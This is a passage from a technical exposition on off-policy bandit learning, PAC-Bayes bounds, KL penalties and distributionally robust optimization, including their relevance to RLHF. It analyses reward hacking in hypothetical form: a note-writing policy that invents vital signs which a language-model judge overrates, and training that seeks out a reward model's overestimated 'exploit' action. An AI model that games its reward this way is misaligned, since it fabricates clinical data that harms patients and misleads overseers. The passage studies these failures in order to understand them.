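If ρ takes an action ten times as often as π does, the log contains a tenth as many examples of that action as it would if ρ had collected the data, so the estimate gives each one ten times the weight. The estimate is right on average as long as π gives some probability to every action that ρ might take. These weights are the density ratios of KL-penalized choice, and they can be very large.

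Suppose the log covers 1,000 visits by similar viewers. The system showed film A 99% of the time and film B 1% of the time. A pleases 60% of viewers and B pleases 50%, with a reward of 1 for each pleased viewer. To estimate the policy "always show B", IPS counts every pleased viewer of B 100 times. The log will contain about five of them, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the estimate is 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the system had shown B on all 1,000 visits, the standard deviation would have been 0.016. The variance is about 200 times larger because B was rare in the log. A chooser who picks the higher of the estimates for "always A" and "always B" will wrongly switch to B in about 30% of such logs.

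The estimate becomes less reliable for rarer actions. If the system had shown B once in 10,000 visits, the estimate would be zero in about 95% of logs and at least 10 in the rest, although no reward exceeds 1.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any π(a_i|x_i) below a minimum value τ with τ in the denominator, so that no weight can exceed 1/τ. With τ = 0.05, each pleased viewer of B counts 20 times instead of 100. The standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.045, but the average estimate also falls, from 0.5 to 0.1. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, point out that this bias is harmless if the chooser wants only a lower bound. When rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the average estimate, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true average.

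### Counterfactual risk minimization

In 2015 Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims proposed a way to choose a policy from such estimates, which they called counterfactual risk minimization. They proved a high-probability bound in which the gap between the clipped estimate and the true reward depends on the sample variance V of the weighted rewards. The bound suggests maximizing

r̂(ρ) − c·√(V(ρ)/n)

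for some positive constant c. Their algorithm for this objective is called POEM. In the two-film example with c = 1, the penalty subtracts one estimated standard error from each score, and the chance of wrongly switching to B falls from about 30% to about 6%. Other researchers have derived the same kind of penalty from distributionally robust optimization.

The bound also contains a measure of the policy class's complexity. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023) object in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* that nobody can compute this measure even for simple classes. Practitioners therefore tune c on held-out data, and the guarantee no longer applies. They also have to judge the tuned policies with the same high-variance estimates that the penalty was meant to correct.

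A policy can also have low variance without staying close to the logging policy. One that avoids every logged action has zero variance, though its estimated reward is zero too.

### The logging policy as a prior

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, replaced the variance penalty with a PAC-Bayes one. To do this they described a policy as a distribution over decision rules. A decision rule h assigns one action to every context. The system draws h from a distribution Q and takes the action h(x), so

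ρ(a|x) = the probability, under Q, that h(x) = a

This covers every policy. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin prove it by drawing the rule's action in each context independently, using the policy's probabilities for that context.

Decision rules now replace the plans from the previous section, and each log record is a test. Rule h scores r_i/max(π(a_i|x_i), τ) on a record if it would have taken the logged action, and zero otherwise. Every record therefore tests every rule, though most scores are zero. The scores lie between 0 and 1/τ. A rule's average score over the log is its clipped estimate, and averaging those estimates over Q gives the clipped estimate for ρ. Averaging over Q works because London and Sandler clip only the logging probability. If they had clipped the whole ratio ρ/π, as Swaminathan and Joachims did, the estimate would no longer be an average over rules.

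With scores in this range, Catoni's bound applies with C = 1/τ:

r\*(ρ) ≥ r̂(ρ) − KL(Q‖P)/λ − λ/(8nτ²) − log(1/ε)/λ

where P is the prior over rules. Suppose there are 60,000 records, τ is 0.01, the divergence is 10 nats and ε is 5%. The best λ is then about 25, a hundredth of what it would be for scores between 0 and 1. The argument therefore calls for a much heavier penalty when the chooser has only logged data. Even so, the margin is 1.04, which is useless for rewards that cannot exceed 1.

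London and Sandler used a bound of McAllester's instead. Writing

B = (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/ε))/(τ(n − 1))

their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − ε and for every Q at once, that

r\*(ρ) ≥ r̂(ρ) − √(2B·(1/τ − r̂(ρ))) − 2B

They use the logging policy as the prior P. PAC-Bayes theorems allow this even though the logging policy produced the data, because they require only that the prior not depend on the data. The service fixed its logging policy before collecting any records, so the prior stays the same whichever log the chooser happens to draw.

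### From divergence to squared distance

To turn the bound into a training method, London and Sandler considered softmax policies. A softmax policy gives each action a score, w·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a list of features and w is a list of weights, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. A decision rule can reproduce these probabilities by adding Gumbel noise to each score and taking the action with the highest total.

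The prior draws w from a Gaussian centered on the logging policy's weights μ₀, with variance σ₀² in each direction. The learned distribution has center μ and a variance σ² no larger than σ₀². Both use the same Gumbel noise, which therefore adds nothing to the divergence, and

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2σ₀²) + (d/2)·log(σ₀²/σ²)

where d is the number of weights. If the variances stay fixed, only the squared distance between the old and new weights depends on what the policy learns. London and Sandler call this penalty logging policy regularization. The familiar L₂ penalty, which shrinks weights toward zero, corresponds to a prior that chooses actions uniformly at random.

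The term (d/2)·log(σ₀²/σ²) drops out of the training objective but still counts in the guarantee. For a model with a weight for each combination of 784 pixels and 10 actions, with σ₀² = 1, σ² = 1/n and n = 59,000 records, the term is about 43,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous. London and Sandler acknowledge that this term can dominate when d is large, and that shrinking σ₀² to remove it makes the squared-distance term too large. In their experiments, they took the squared-distance penalty from the theorem but tuned its weight by cross-validation.

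They ran these experiments on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of 10 categories of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which has images of 100 categories of objects. They trained a logging policy on 1,000 labeled images, then used it to choose a label for each of the remaining training images. The log recorded the chosen label, its probability and a reward of 1 if the label was right. They repeated this with 10 random splits of the data. The table gives the average reward on 10,000 test images, which is the probability of choosing the right label.

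| Method | Penalty | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | None | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Clipped IPS | Distance from zero | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | Variance | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Clipped IPS | Distance from logging policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Weighted log-likelihood | Distance from logging policy | 0.798 | 0.614 |

The weighted log-likelihood method replaces each action probability in the IPS estimate with its logarithm, which makes the optimization easier. On Fashion-MNIST, the differences between POEM and the two methods that penalize distance from the logging policy were not statistically significant, but POEM took about 25% longer than clipped IPS with that penalty. On CIFAR-100, only the methods that stayed near the logging policy improved on it.

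The CIFAR-100 result partly reflects the logging policy's training. That policy was trained on 1,000 correctly labeled images, and a penalty centered on its weights carries over what it learned. The other methods started from zero and were trained only on rewards for single guesses. To test this explanation, London and Sandler ran a separate experiment in which they moved the logging policy toward uniform guessing, and the new penalty's advantage gradually disappeared. When the logging policy was worse than uniform guessing, the ordinary L₂ penalty did better.

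They also tried the method with an unknown logging policy. They estimated the policy's weights from the logged actions, ignoring the rewards, and penalized distance from the estimate. The average rewards hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, clipped IPS averaged 0.546 instead of 0.555, and the average for the weighted log-likelihood was the same to three decimals.

### Certifying an improvement

Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin propose using the guarantee itself to decide whether to deploy a new policy. They find the policy with the highest guaranteed reward and deploy it only if that figure exceeds the logging policy's reward, which can be measured accurately from the log. Otherwise the service keeps its current policy and collects more data. This needs no held-out set and no tuning of the penalty's weight, but it needs a tight bound.

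London and Sandler's bound is loose because McAllester's inequality works best when losses are close to zero. To apply it, they multiplied the rewards by τ and subtracted the result from 1. With τ = 0.1 and an estimated reward of 0.7, the loss becomes 0.93. The loss could approach zero only if the estimated reward approached 1/τ, which is 10 here. In practice, the margin therefore grows roughly as (1/τ)·√(KL/n).

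Sakhi and colleagues replaced McAllester's bound with another bound of Catoni's. With k = (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ε))/n, it guarantees

r\*(ρ) ≥ max over t > 0 of (exp(tτ·r̂(ρ) − k) − 1)/(τ(eᵗ − 1))

This is the Seeger–Langford bound in another form. It accounts for how a quantity between 0 and 1 also has little variance when its average is close to 1. Sakhi and colleagues prove that it is never worse than London and Sandler's bound. With 57,000 records, a divergence of 100 nats, ε = 5%, and τ and the estimated reward as before, it guarantees a true reward of 0.55, compared with 0.05 for London and Sandler's.

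They describe its margin as of order KL/(τn), but their calculation rounds a factor of about 0.99 on the estimate up to 1. A margin that shrinks to zero as records accumulate is of order √(r̂·KL/(τn)), which is still a large improvement when τ is small. Flynn and colleagues report a similar dependence on τ and n for Bernstein-type bounds, which take variance into account.

Sakhi and colleagues also derived a bound of this type. It subtracts a baseline b from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

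r̂_b(ρ) = b + (1/n)·Σ (r_i − b)·ρ(a_i|x_i)/max(π(a_i|x_i), τ)

They write the baseline as a cost, ξ = −b, and recommend ξ = −1/2. For rewards between 0 and 1, the square of r_i − b is then at most 1/4 instead of 1, which reduces the variance term. But some adjusted rewards are then negative, so clipping no longer always lowers the estimate. The bound subtracts an allowance for this, which the chooser can calculate from the logging probabilities.

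The rest of the margin has two parts. The first, about √(KL/(2n)), accounts for chance in which contexts were logged. The second, of order √(V·KL/n) when b = 1/2, accounts for chance in which actions the logging policy took. V is the average of 1/π(a|x) under the new policy, adjusted for clipped actions, so it is small when the new policy mostly takes actions that were common in the log. In the numerical example, if V is 2 and the new policy takes no action with a logging probability below τ, the guarantee rises from 0.55 to about 0.62.

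Sakhi and colleagues compared the bounds on Fashion-MNIST and three larger classification problems, with 10 to 101 actions and about 29,000 to 154,000 logged records. As before, a policy trained on a small labeled sample generated each log, and they varied this policy from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. Each guarantee had a 5% chance of failure. London and Sandler's bound never certified an improvement over the logging policy. The Catoni-type bound usually did, but not for some peaked logging policies on two of the datasets. The Bernstein-type bound with ξ = −1/2 certified an improvement every time.

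The bounds with better guarantees also produced policies with better test rewards. This is good evidence for using a PAC-Bayes penalty at its theoretically derived strength, at least where the log records the true reward and the logging probabilities are known exactly.

### Smoothing the weights

Clipping treats all logging probabilities below τ alike, and later researchers replaced it with gentler corrections. Exponential smoothing divides by π(a|x) raised to a power between 0 and 1. Implicit exploration divides by π(a|x) + γ for a small positive γ. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, instead looked for the correction that gives the tightest guarantee within a broad class of bounds. In the PAC-Bayes version of their answer, a logged reward r counts as

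(1/s)·log(1 + s·r/π(a|x))

for a positive smoothing parameter s, multiplied by the new policy's probability of taking the action. In the two-film example with s = 1/√1,000, a pleased viewer of film B counts about 45 times instead of 100. If B had been a one-in-10,000 choice, the count would be about 182 instead of 10,000. Rewards for common actions hardly change.

The logarithm fits the PAC-Bayes proof well. For a single decision rule h, let X be the unclipped IPS score from one record, so that the average of X is r\*(h). The smoothed score is log(1 + sX)/s. Multiplying it by s and exponentiating gives 1 + sX, whose average is 1 + s·r\*(h), and this is at most exp(s·r\*(h)). Since the records are independent,

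E_S[exp(sn·(r̂_s(h) − r\*(h)))] ≤ 1

where r̂_s(h) is the rule's average smoothed score. The remaining steps are the same as in Catoni's proof, and they give

r\*(ρ) ≥ r̂_s(ρ) − (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/ε))/(sn)

The inverse temperature is λ = sn. The bound requires nonnegative rewards and known logging probabilities. It requires no upper limit on the weights or separate allowance for noise, because the smoothing already lowers the estimate enough.

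The 2024 paper reports tests in 200 simulated settings. On average, the policy with the best guarantee was certified to achieve 26% of the possible improvement over the logging policy and actually achieved 37%. The certified share was well above those for clipping, exponential smoothing and implicit exploration, while the achieved share was about the same as implicit exploration's. In another 110 settings, the task was to pick the best of four given policies, including the logging policy. Choosing by the lower bound never selected a policy worse than the logging policy, whereas choosing by raw IPS estimates sometimes did.

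Sakhi and colleagues also limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one available. If Q\* is the distribution over rules that produces the best policy, the shortfall is at most

s·W + 2·(KL(Q\*‖P) + log(2/ε))/(sn)

where W is large if the logging policy seldom took the actions that the best policy takes. Poor coverage of other actions does not matter. But if the best actions are rare in the log, both terms can be large, and the penalty may keep the chooser near a mediocre policy.

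A company can respond by redeploying. In *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, Haddouche and Sakhi (2025) extend the guarantee to a system that repeatedly updates its policy, collects new records and retrains on all of them. The prior remains the first logging policy, and the penalty per nat of divergence from it falls as the log grows. They note that if any distribution over rules is allowed, the best one at every stage is again the Gibbs posterior.

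The experiments started from uniform guessing and kept the total number of records fixed. On CIFAR-100, where added noise limited even perfect guesses to an average reward of 0.8, one update gave a reward of 0.197, ten gave 0.406, and a hundred gave 0.508, or 0.558 with an improved estimator. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ten updates raised the reward from 0.674 to 0.782, and further updates did not help. Since the total was fixed, the gains came from collecting later records with better policies.

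### Rule-level and action-level divergence

The penalty in these theorems is KL(Q‖P), the divergence between distributions over decision rules. RLHF instead penalizes divergence between distributions over responses to each prompt, which corresponds here to KL(ρ‖π) in a given context x. This action-level divergence is never larger than the rule-level one, because many rules that differ elsewhere take the same action in x, and merging outcomes this way cannot increase KL divergence.

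The two are equal when there are no contexts. A deterministic rule is then an action, and Flynn and colleagues show that the PAC-Bayes objective becomes the IPS estimate minus KL(ρ‖π)/λ. They connect this to reinforcement learning algorithms such as Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization, which also limit how far a policy moves. With many contexts, however, the two can differ greatly.

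Suppose a log has 10,000 records, each from a different context. Every context offers two actions, and the logging policy picks each with equal probability. The reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever action is taken. A new policy repeats the logged action wherever the reward was 1 and takes the other action wherever it was 0. In contexts outside the log, it copies the logging policy. Its IPS estimate is about 1, because about half the records have a reward of 1 and IPS counts each of those twice. Its true expected reward is 0.5, the same as every other policy's.

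The new policy's action-level divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, in every logged context, regardless of the log's length. With a prior that treats contexts independently, the rule-level divergence is 10,000 times as large, or about 6,900 nats. The PAC-Bayes penalty therefore reflects that the policy has fitted 10,000 separate chance outcomes. With logarithmic smoothing and s = 0.01, the Gibbs posterior over rules multiplies the odds of each rewarded action by only 1.02, so it stays very close to the logging policy.

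Smaller departures can mislead too. If the new policy chooses the lucky action with probability 0.6, its action-level divergence is only about 0.02 nats, but the estimate is still 0.1 too high. More records of the same kind would not reduce the error.

Aminian, Behnamnia and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data*, prove a bound that uses action-level KL, but it covers only a policy fixed before the log because it relies on Bernstein's inequality for a single policy. The coin-flip policy would violate it. They use the bound to motivate a penalty that developers can compute even from records with missing rewards. They also show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the true rewards of ρ and π differ by at most √(KL(ρ‖π)/2), where KL is the average action-level divergence. A policy within 0.02 nats of the logging policy can therefore lose at most 0.1 of true reward.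 This holds however the chooser found the policy, but the same limit applies to gains, and it gives no reason to expect a gain.

A small measured KL is therefore not enough for a PAC-Bayes guarantee in RLHF. Suppose a trained model is 10 nats from its reference model on each of 10,000 prompts. Its rule-level divergence is at least 10 nats, and with a prior that treats prompts independently it is 100,000 nats. A prior that links similar prompts could give a much lower divergence, because one change in the rules could explain the changes on many prompts. But the chooser would have to specify that prior before seeing the data and compute the divergence from it.

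The penalty also depends on how the chooser represents the policy. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin show that two families of policies can approach the same deterministic behavior with different penalties. A softmax policy with Gumbel noise has to increase its weights without limit, which takes it far from the prior. Their Gaussian policies can keep the same center and reduce the variance, which incurs a smaller penalty even though the two policies end up taking the same actions.

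### The guarantee covers the logged reward

Inverse propensity scoring corrects for which actions the logging policy took, but it does not correct the rewards. If the logged rewards are a proxy, every bound in this section applies to the average proxy reward.

Suppose a hospital logs the scores that a language-model judge gives to clinical notes, and the judge overrates notes with invented vital signs by 0.5. The logging policy averages 0.70, and a new policy is guaranteed to average at least 0.80. If 2% of the old policy's notes and 40% of the new policy's have this fault, the old policy's true reward is 0.69, while the new policy's may be as low as 0.60. The hospital would certify an improvement of 0.10 but might deploy a policy that is worse by 0.09. With more records, it could estimate the judge's average score more precisely, but the judge would still overrate the faulty notes by the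 same amount.

The image experiments could not expose this problem because their rewards depended on whether a guess matched the correct label. Rewards in commercial logs are less reliable. In online advertising, which Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues give as an example, the reward is whether the user clicks.

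## The argument from worst-case robustness

PAC-Bayes bounds hold because random errors in the scores tend to average out. The robustness argument instead treats the KL penalty as a way to trade a lower average score for a guarantee that would hold even if an adversary picked the errors, within limits. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives two results, one about adversarial changes in the distribution of outcomes and one about adversarial changes in the rewards. Only the second applies directly to KL-penalized choice.

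The result about distributions belongs to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of operations research. A planner who does not know the exact distribution of demand, prices or weather considers a set of distributions around a best guess, and makes the decision that minimizes the highest expected loss across that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and connects it to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones.

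### The worst distribution in a KL ball

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the set contain every distribution Q within r nats of the best guess P. They show that the worst expected loss in this KL ball is

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over α > 0 of {αr + α·log E_P[exp(ℓ/α)]}

where ℓ is the loss. The change-of-measure inequality, with h = ℓ/α, proves half of this. For every positive α,

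E_Q[ℓ] ≤ α·KL(Q‖P) + α·log E_P[exp(ℓ/α)]

and the divergence is at most r, so no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above the stated minimum. The other half of the proof needs a distribution that reaches it. The inequality becomes an equality when Q is P tilted toward high losses, with a density ratio proportional to exp(ℓ/α). Choosing α so that this Q lies exactly r nats from P makes the two sides of the formula equal. If r is large enough for the ball to include a distribution that puts all its weight on the largest loss, the worst case is simply that loss.

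Suppose a plan fails 10% of the time, with a loss of 1 for failure and 0 for success. In a ball of radius 0.1 nats, the worst failure probability is about 25.7%, with α ≈ 0.88. A planner who uses this ball would prefer a plan that always loses 0.2, although its average loss is twice as high. But if every available plan can only succeed or fail, using the ball never changes the choice. Hu and Hong show that the plan with the lowest failure probability under P also has the lowest worst-case failure probability.

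For a small radius the formula simplifies. When α is large, α·log E_P[exp(ℓ/α)] is about E_P[ℓ] + V/(2α), where V is the variance of the loss under P. Adding αr and minimizing gives α = √(V/(2r)) and a worst expected loss of about

E_P[ℓ] + √(2rV)

In the example this gives 0.234 instead of 0.257, and at a radius of 0.01 it gives 0.142 instead of 0.145. For normally distributed losses it is exact at every radius, and the worst distribution has the same variance and a higher mean. The term √(2rV) is the same expression as σ√(2K), Aouad and colleagues' bound on the gain in reward from K nats of divergence.

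In tests reported in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020), decisions based on a KL ball had a much narrower spread of costs and a slightly worse average. Hu and Hong warn that if the loss has a heavy right tail under P, so that E_P[exp(ℓ/α)] is infinite for every α, the worst expected loss is infinite however small the ball is. They also warn that there may be no practical guideline for choosing r.

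The radius can usefully be interpreted as a limit on the probability of a positive loss. If the average loss is at most zero under every distribution within log(1/β) nats of P, then the probability of a positive loss under P is at most β. If that probability were higher, conditioning P on a positive loss would give a distribution within the radius whose average loss is positive. A 5% limit corresponds to a radius of about 3 nats.

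### Reweighting the log

*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian et al., 2019) applies DRO to logged bandit data. The best guess P gives every record in the log equal weight, and a record's loss is minus its clipped, reweighted reward. The adversary then gives some records more weight than others.

For a small chi-squared ball of radius ε, the worst average loss is exactly the ordinary average plus √(εV), where V is the variance across records. POEM uses this variance penalty. For a KL ball of radius r, the penalty is √(2rV) to a first approximation, so a penalty of one standard error corresponds to a radius of 1/(2n) for n records, or 0.0005 nats for 1,000 records. Faury and colleagues give √(εV) for both balls, which leaves out a factor of two for KL as they define it.

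The radius can be set from a confidence level. For a policy fixed beforehand, a chi-squared radius of 3.84/n makes the worst-case loss an upper bound on the true expected loss with probability at least 95%, in the limit of a large log. The penalty is then 1.96 standard errors, and as in the PAC-Bayes argument, more data justify a smaller one. But the guarantee covers one policy at a time, and Faury and colleagues note that covering the policy the chooser finally selects would take a stronger result. Showing that the ball contains the true distribution is one way to get it.

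They also propose a method that uses the KL version directly. It weights each record by the exponential of its loss divided by a temperature, which they treat as a tuning parameter. They report that the method outperformed existing methods on four datasets.

The adversary in this argument can change how often each kind of record occurs, but not the reward recorded in it. The judge that overrates invented vital signs gives the notes containing them high scores, so the adversary puts less weight on those notes and more on low-scoring ones. The worst-case average may therefore guard against changes in the mix of patients while leaving every inflated score uncorrected.

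### The agent tilts the other way

The DRO adversary tilts P toward high losses, whereas KL-penalized choice tilts π toward high scores. Both calculations use the quantity

(1/t)·log E_π[exp(t·r̂)]

with opposite signs of t. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that it runs from the minimum of r̂, as t goes to minus infinity, through the average at t = 0, to the maximum as t goes to plus infinity. Economists call it a certainty equivalent, the sure reward that a chooser with a given attitude to risk would accept in place of a gamble. With negative t, it is the value that an adversary can force by shifting the distribution at a price of 1/|t| per nat. In finance, minus this value is the entropic risk measure. With t = λ, it is the best value of the KL-penalized objective.

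In the three-action example, the average proxy reward under the prior is 0.530. The certainty equivalent is 0.510 at t = −10, which is the value a cautious evaluator of the prior would use, and 0.607 at t = 10, which is the value the agent's objective reaches.

Kuhn and colleagues describe an optimistic counterpart of DRO, which is based on the best distribution in the set. KL-penalized choice has the same algebra, but the agent controls the probabilities of its actions, so it isn't being optimistic about which ones will occur. Any unjustified optimism is in r̂, which this calculation takes as given. The duality behind DRO therefore does not justify the agent's tilt.

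### An adversary who changes the rewards

The duality that does bear on the agent keeps the chosen distribution fixed and lets the adversary lower the rewards. For any ρ,

E_ρ[r̂] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ = min over Δ of E_ρ[r̂ − Δ], where E_π[exp(λΔ)] ≤ 1

Here Δ(a) is the reduction in the reward of action a, so a negative Δ(a) is an increase. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this constraint and extends it to sequential decisions.

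The proof again uses the change-of-measure inequality. With h = λΔ it gives

E_ρ[Δ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π)/λ + (1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λΔ)]

The constraint makes the logarithm zero or negative, so the adversary can lower the average reward by at most KL(ρ‖π)/λ. The reduction

Δ(a) = (1/λ)·log(ρ(a)/π(a))

achieves this limit. Its average under ρ is KL(ρ‖π)/λ, and it meets the constraint because E_π[ρ/π] = 1. The adversary thus takes most from the actions whose probability the agent has raised most, and raises the reward of actions that the agent has made less likely.

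The true reward is r̂ minus the proxy's overestimate e. If e satisfies the constraint, the penalized objective is a lower bound on the average true reward. The Gibbs distribution ρ_λ maximizes this bound, so it is the agent's best strategy against this adversary. Unlike the DRO result, this result supports the direction of the agent's tilt.

For the Gibbs distribution, log(ρ_λ/π) equals λr̂ minus a constant, so the worst reduction is

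Δ(a) = r̂(a) − (1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λr̂)]

Subtracting the worst-case cost from each action's reward leaves every action with the same net reward, which equals the value of the objective. The agent then has no reason to prefer any action. Ortega and Lee call this indifference and connect it to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which each player leaves the other indifferent among the options the other uses. Their adversary faces an exponential penalty instead of a constraint, so their formula for the worst-case costs has an extra constant, which does not affect the choice.

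Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the sequential case with a small grid in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving up or down toward the water. A heavier KL penalty makes the agent robust to larger reductions in reward but lowers the value of its objective.

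### A two-action example

Brekelmans and colleagues also give an example with two actions, which have proxy rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and equal prior probability. At λ = 1, the objective is log((e^1.1 + e^0.8)/2) ≈ 0.961. The agent takes the better-scoring action about 57% of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.139 and raises the other's by 0.161, so both become 0.961. The table also includes a heavier and a lighter penalty.

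| λ | Probability of the better-scoring action | Floor | Reduction from 1.1 | Reduction from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.951 | 0.149 | −0.151 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.961 | 0.139 | −0.161 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.036 | 0.064 | −0.236 |

At λ = 1, an agent that always took the better-scoring action would have a floor of only 0.407, since its divergence from the prior is log 2, or 0.693 nats. To push the reward toward that floor, the adversary would have to make the neglected action arbitrarily good, because the constraint allows a large overestimate of one action only if the proxy greatly underestimates the other. An agent that followed the prior would have a floor of 0.95, its average proxy reward.

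Even in the worst case, the Gibbs agent does better than that average. The adversary does the most damage by making the two actions equally good, at 0.961 each. The agent's only error is then to have relied on differences in score that turned out to be meaningless.

A high floor also doesn't mean the agent does better than the prior. Suppose λ = 1 and the true rewards are 0.844 for the action that scored 1.1 and 1.144 for the one that scored 0.8. These errors satisfy the constraint. The Gibbs agent averages 0.972, which is above its floor, as guaranteed, but below the prior's average of 0.994. The proxy ranks the actions in the wrong order, so tilting toward its scores lowers the average reward.

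### Which errors the guarantee covers

Because the exponential function is convex, the constraint E_π[exp(λe)] ≤ 1 requires the average overestimate under π to be zero or negative. If the average is zero, every action with positive prior probability must have zero error. The set therefore excludes any proxy that is right on average under π but wrong about some of those actions.

The chooser can cover other proxies by subtracting an allowance. Rearranging the change-of-measure inequality gives

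E_ρ[r\*] ≥ E_ρ[r̂] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ − (1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λe)]

This holds for any proxy. In the three-action example, the proxy is wrong only about the exploit. At λ = 10, the allowance is 0.116, which lowers the floor from 0.607 to 0.491, and the agent's true average is about 0.70. At λ = 30, the floor without the allowance is 0.735, but the true average is 0.57, so the original guarantee fails because of the exploit. Subtracting the allowance of 0.693 gives a floor of 0.042, which is true but nearly useless.

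Catoni's PAC-Bayes proof bounds the same quantity, E_π[exp(λe)], using independent tests that are right on average. In the robustness argument, the bound on the errors is an assumption, because nothing comparable justifies it.

In return, the robustness argument doesn't require random errors. A reward model may overrate the same response every time, as long as large overestimates are rare enough under π. If the overestimates of responses drawn from π follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the allowance is λs²/2. The calculation that Aouad and colleagues applied to rewards then shows that the average overestimate under ρ is at most

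s·√(2KL(ρ‖π))

With s = 0.1 and a divergence of 2 nats, this is 0.2. If the overestimates instead have a heavy right tail, the allowance is infinite for every positive λ, for the same reason that Hu and Hong's worst-case loss is infinite. Whether the errors of real reward models satisfy such a condition is an empirical question.

The allowance also shows when the guarantee implies an improvement on the prior. For small λ, the objective exceeds the prior's average proxy reward by about λV/2, where V is the variance of the scores under π. With normal errors of mean zero, the corrected floor is therefore above the prior's true average only if V is larger than s², the variance of the errors.

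### The penalty determines the adversary

The main weakness of the insurance argument is that the adversary's constraint comes from the penalty itself. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a much more general duality. Under mild technical conditions, any concave objective is equivalent to a problem with an adversarial reward, and the objective determines the adversary's penalty for each change to the reward. This applies even to imitation learning, where the agent copies an expert and has no reward function. Ortega and Lee likewise derive an adversary for the quadratic risk penalty of portfolio theory. So the existence of an adversary cannot show that KL is a better penalty than the alternatives.

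Husain and colleagues also prove that the penalized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. In the KL case this is less informative than it sounds, because the worst-case reward makes the agent indifferent among all actions, so every policy is optimal for it.

The same penalty can correspond to more than one set of errors. Brekelmans and colleagues compare their set with an earlier one from Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor, who limited the reduction for each action separately. The Brekelmans set is larger and has a different shape, but both sets lead to the same penalized objective. A developer who adopts the KL penalty has therefore not decided which errors to guard against.

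A developer who raises λ is also assuming that the reward model's errors are smaller, although the model hasn't improved. The constraint limits the reduction for an action with prior probability p to at most log(1/p)/λ. For the exploit in the three-action example, this limit is 0.92 at λ = 10 and 0.31 at λ = 30, but the reward model overestimates the exploit's reward by 1 in both cases.

Defenders of the argument can answer that any robust method needs some set of possible errors, and that the developer can specify this set first and derive the penalty from it. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent can turn uncertainty about its estimated reward into a penalty, which they consider especially relevant when the reward comes from people's preferences. Derman and colleagues derive the regularizer from a set specified in advance. In the normal-error case, an estimate of s and a target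 divergence would determine λ.

Current work on DRO in finance also builds the set from outside information. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines KL neighborhoods with a fixed mean, and in other models it requires a minimum amount of stress in the tail of the loss distribution. It describes such sets as combining statistical evidence with stress scenarios and expert or regulatory judgment. A comparable set for RLHF would start from measured differences between r̂ and r\*. Those measurements would then justify the penalty, and the duality would only translate them into a value of λ.

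Another reply is that an adversary is a reasonable model of training. A reward model's errors do not change in response to the policy, but training searches for high scores, so it tends to find overestimates wherever they are. This is a good reason to expect worse errors under ρ than under π, but it does not establish that the errors satisfy the constraint. The exploit is an overestimate that training would find even though the constraint excludes it.

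There is also evidence that randomized policies can cope with unexpected changes. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained one policy to push a puck to a goal with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with a bonus for randomness. When they then put an obstacle in the way, the ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the randomized policy often went around it. However, reaching the goal was still the right objective in this test, and using many routes would not have helped if the policy had been rewarded for reaching the wrong goal.

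### What an entropy bonus is robust to

The bonus in the puck experiment is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. With N possible actions,

entropy of ρ = log N − KL(ρ‖uniform)

An entropy bonus therefore differs from a KL penalty with a uniform prior only by a constant, so the two lead to the same policy. Researchers have still drawn opposite conclusions about what that policy is robust to.

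Eysenbach and Levine wrote that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". They were discussing changes in the environment, and recommended training on a more pessimistic reward to guard against them. Brekelmans and colleagues found that the plots in Eysenbach and Levine's paper suggest a similar conclusion about changes in the reward. They also report that one of the paper's appendices concludes that a larger entropy bonus can make a policy less robust.

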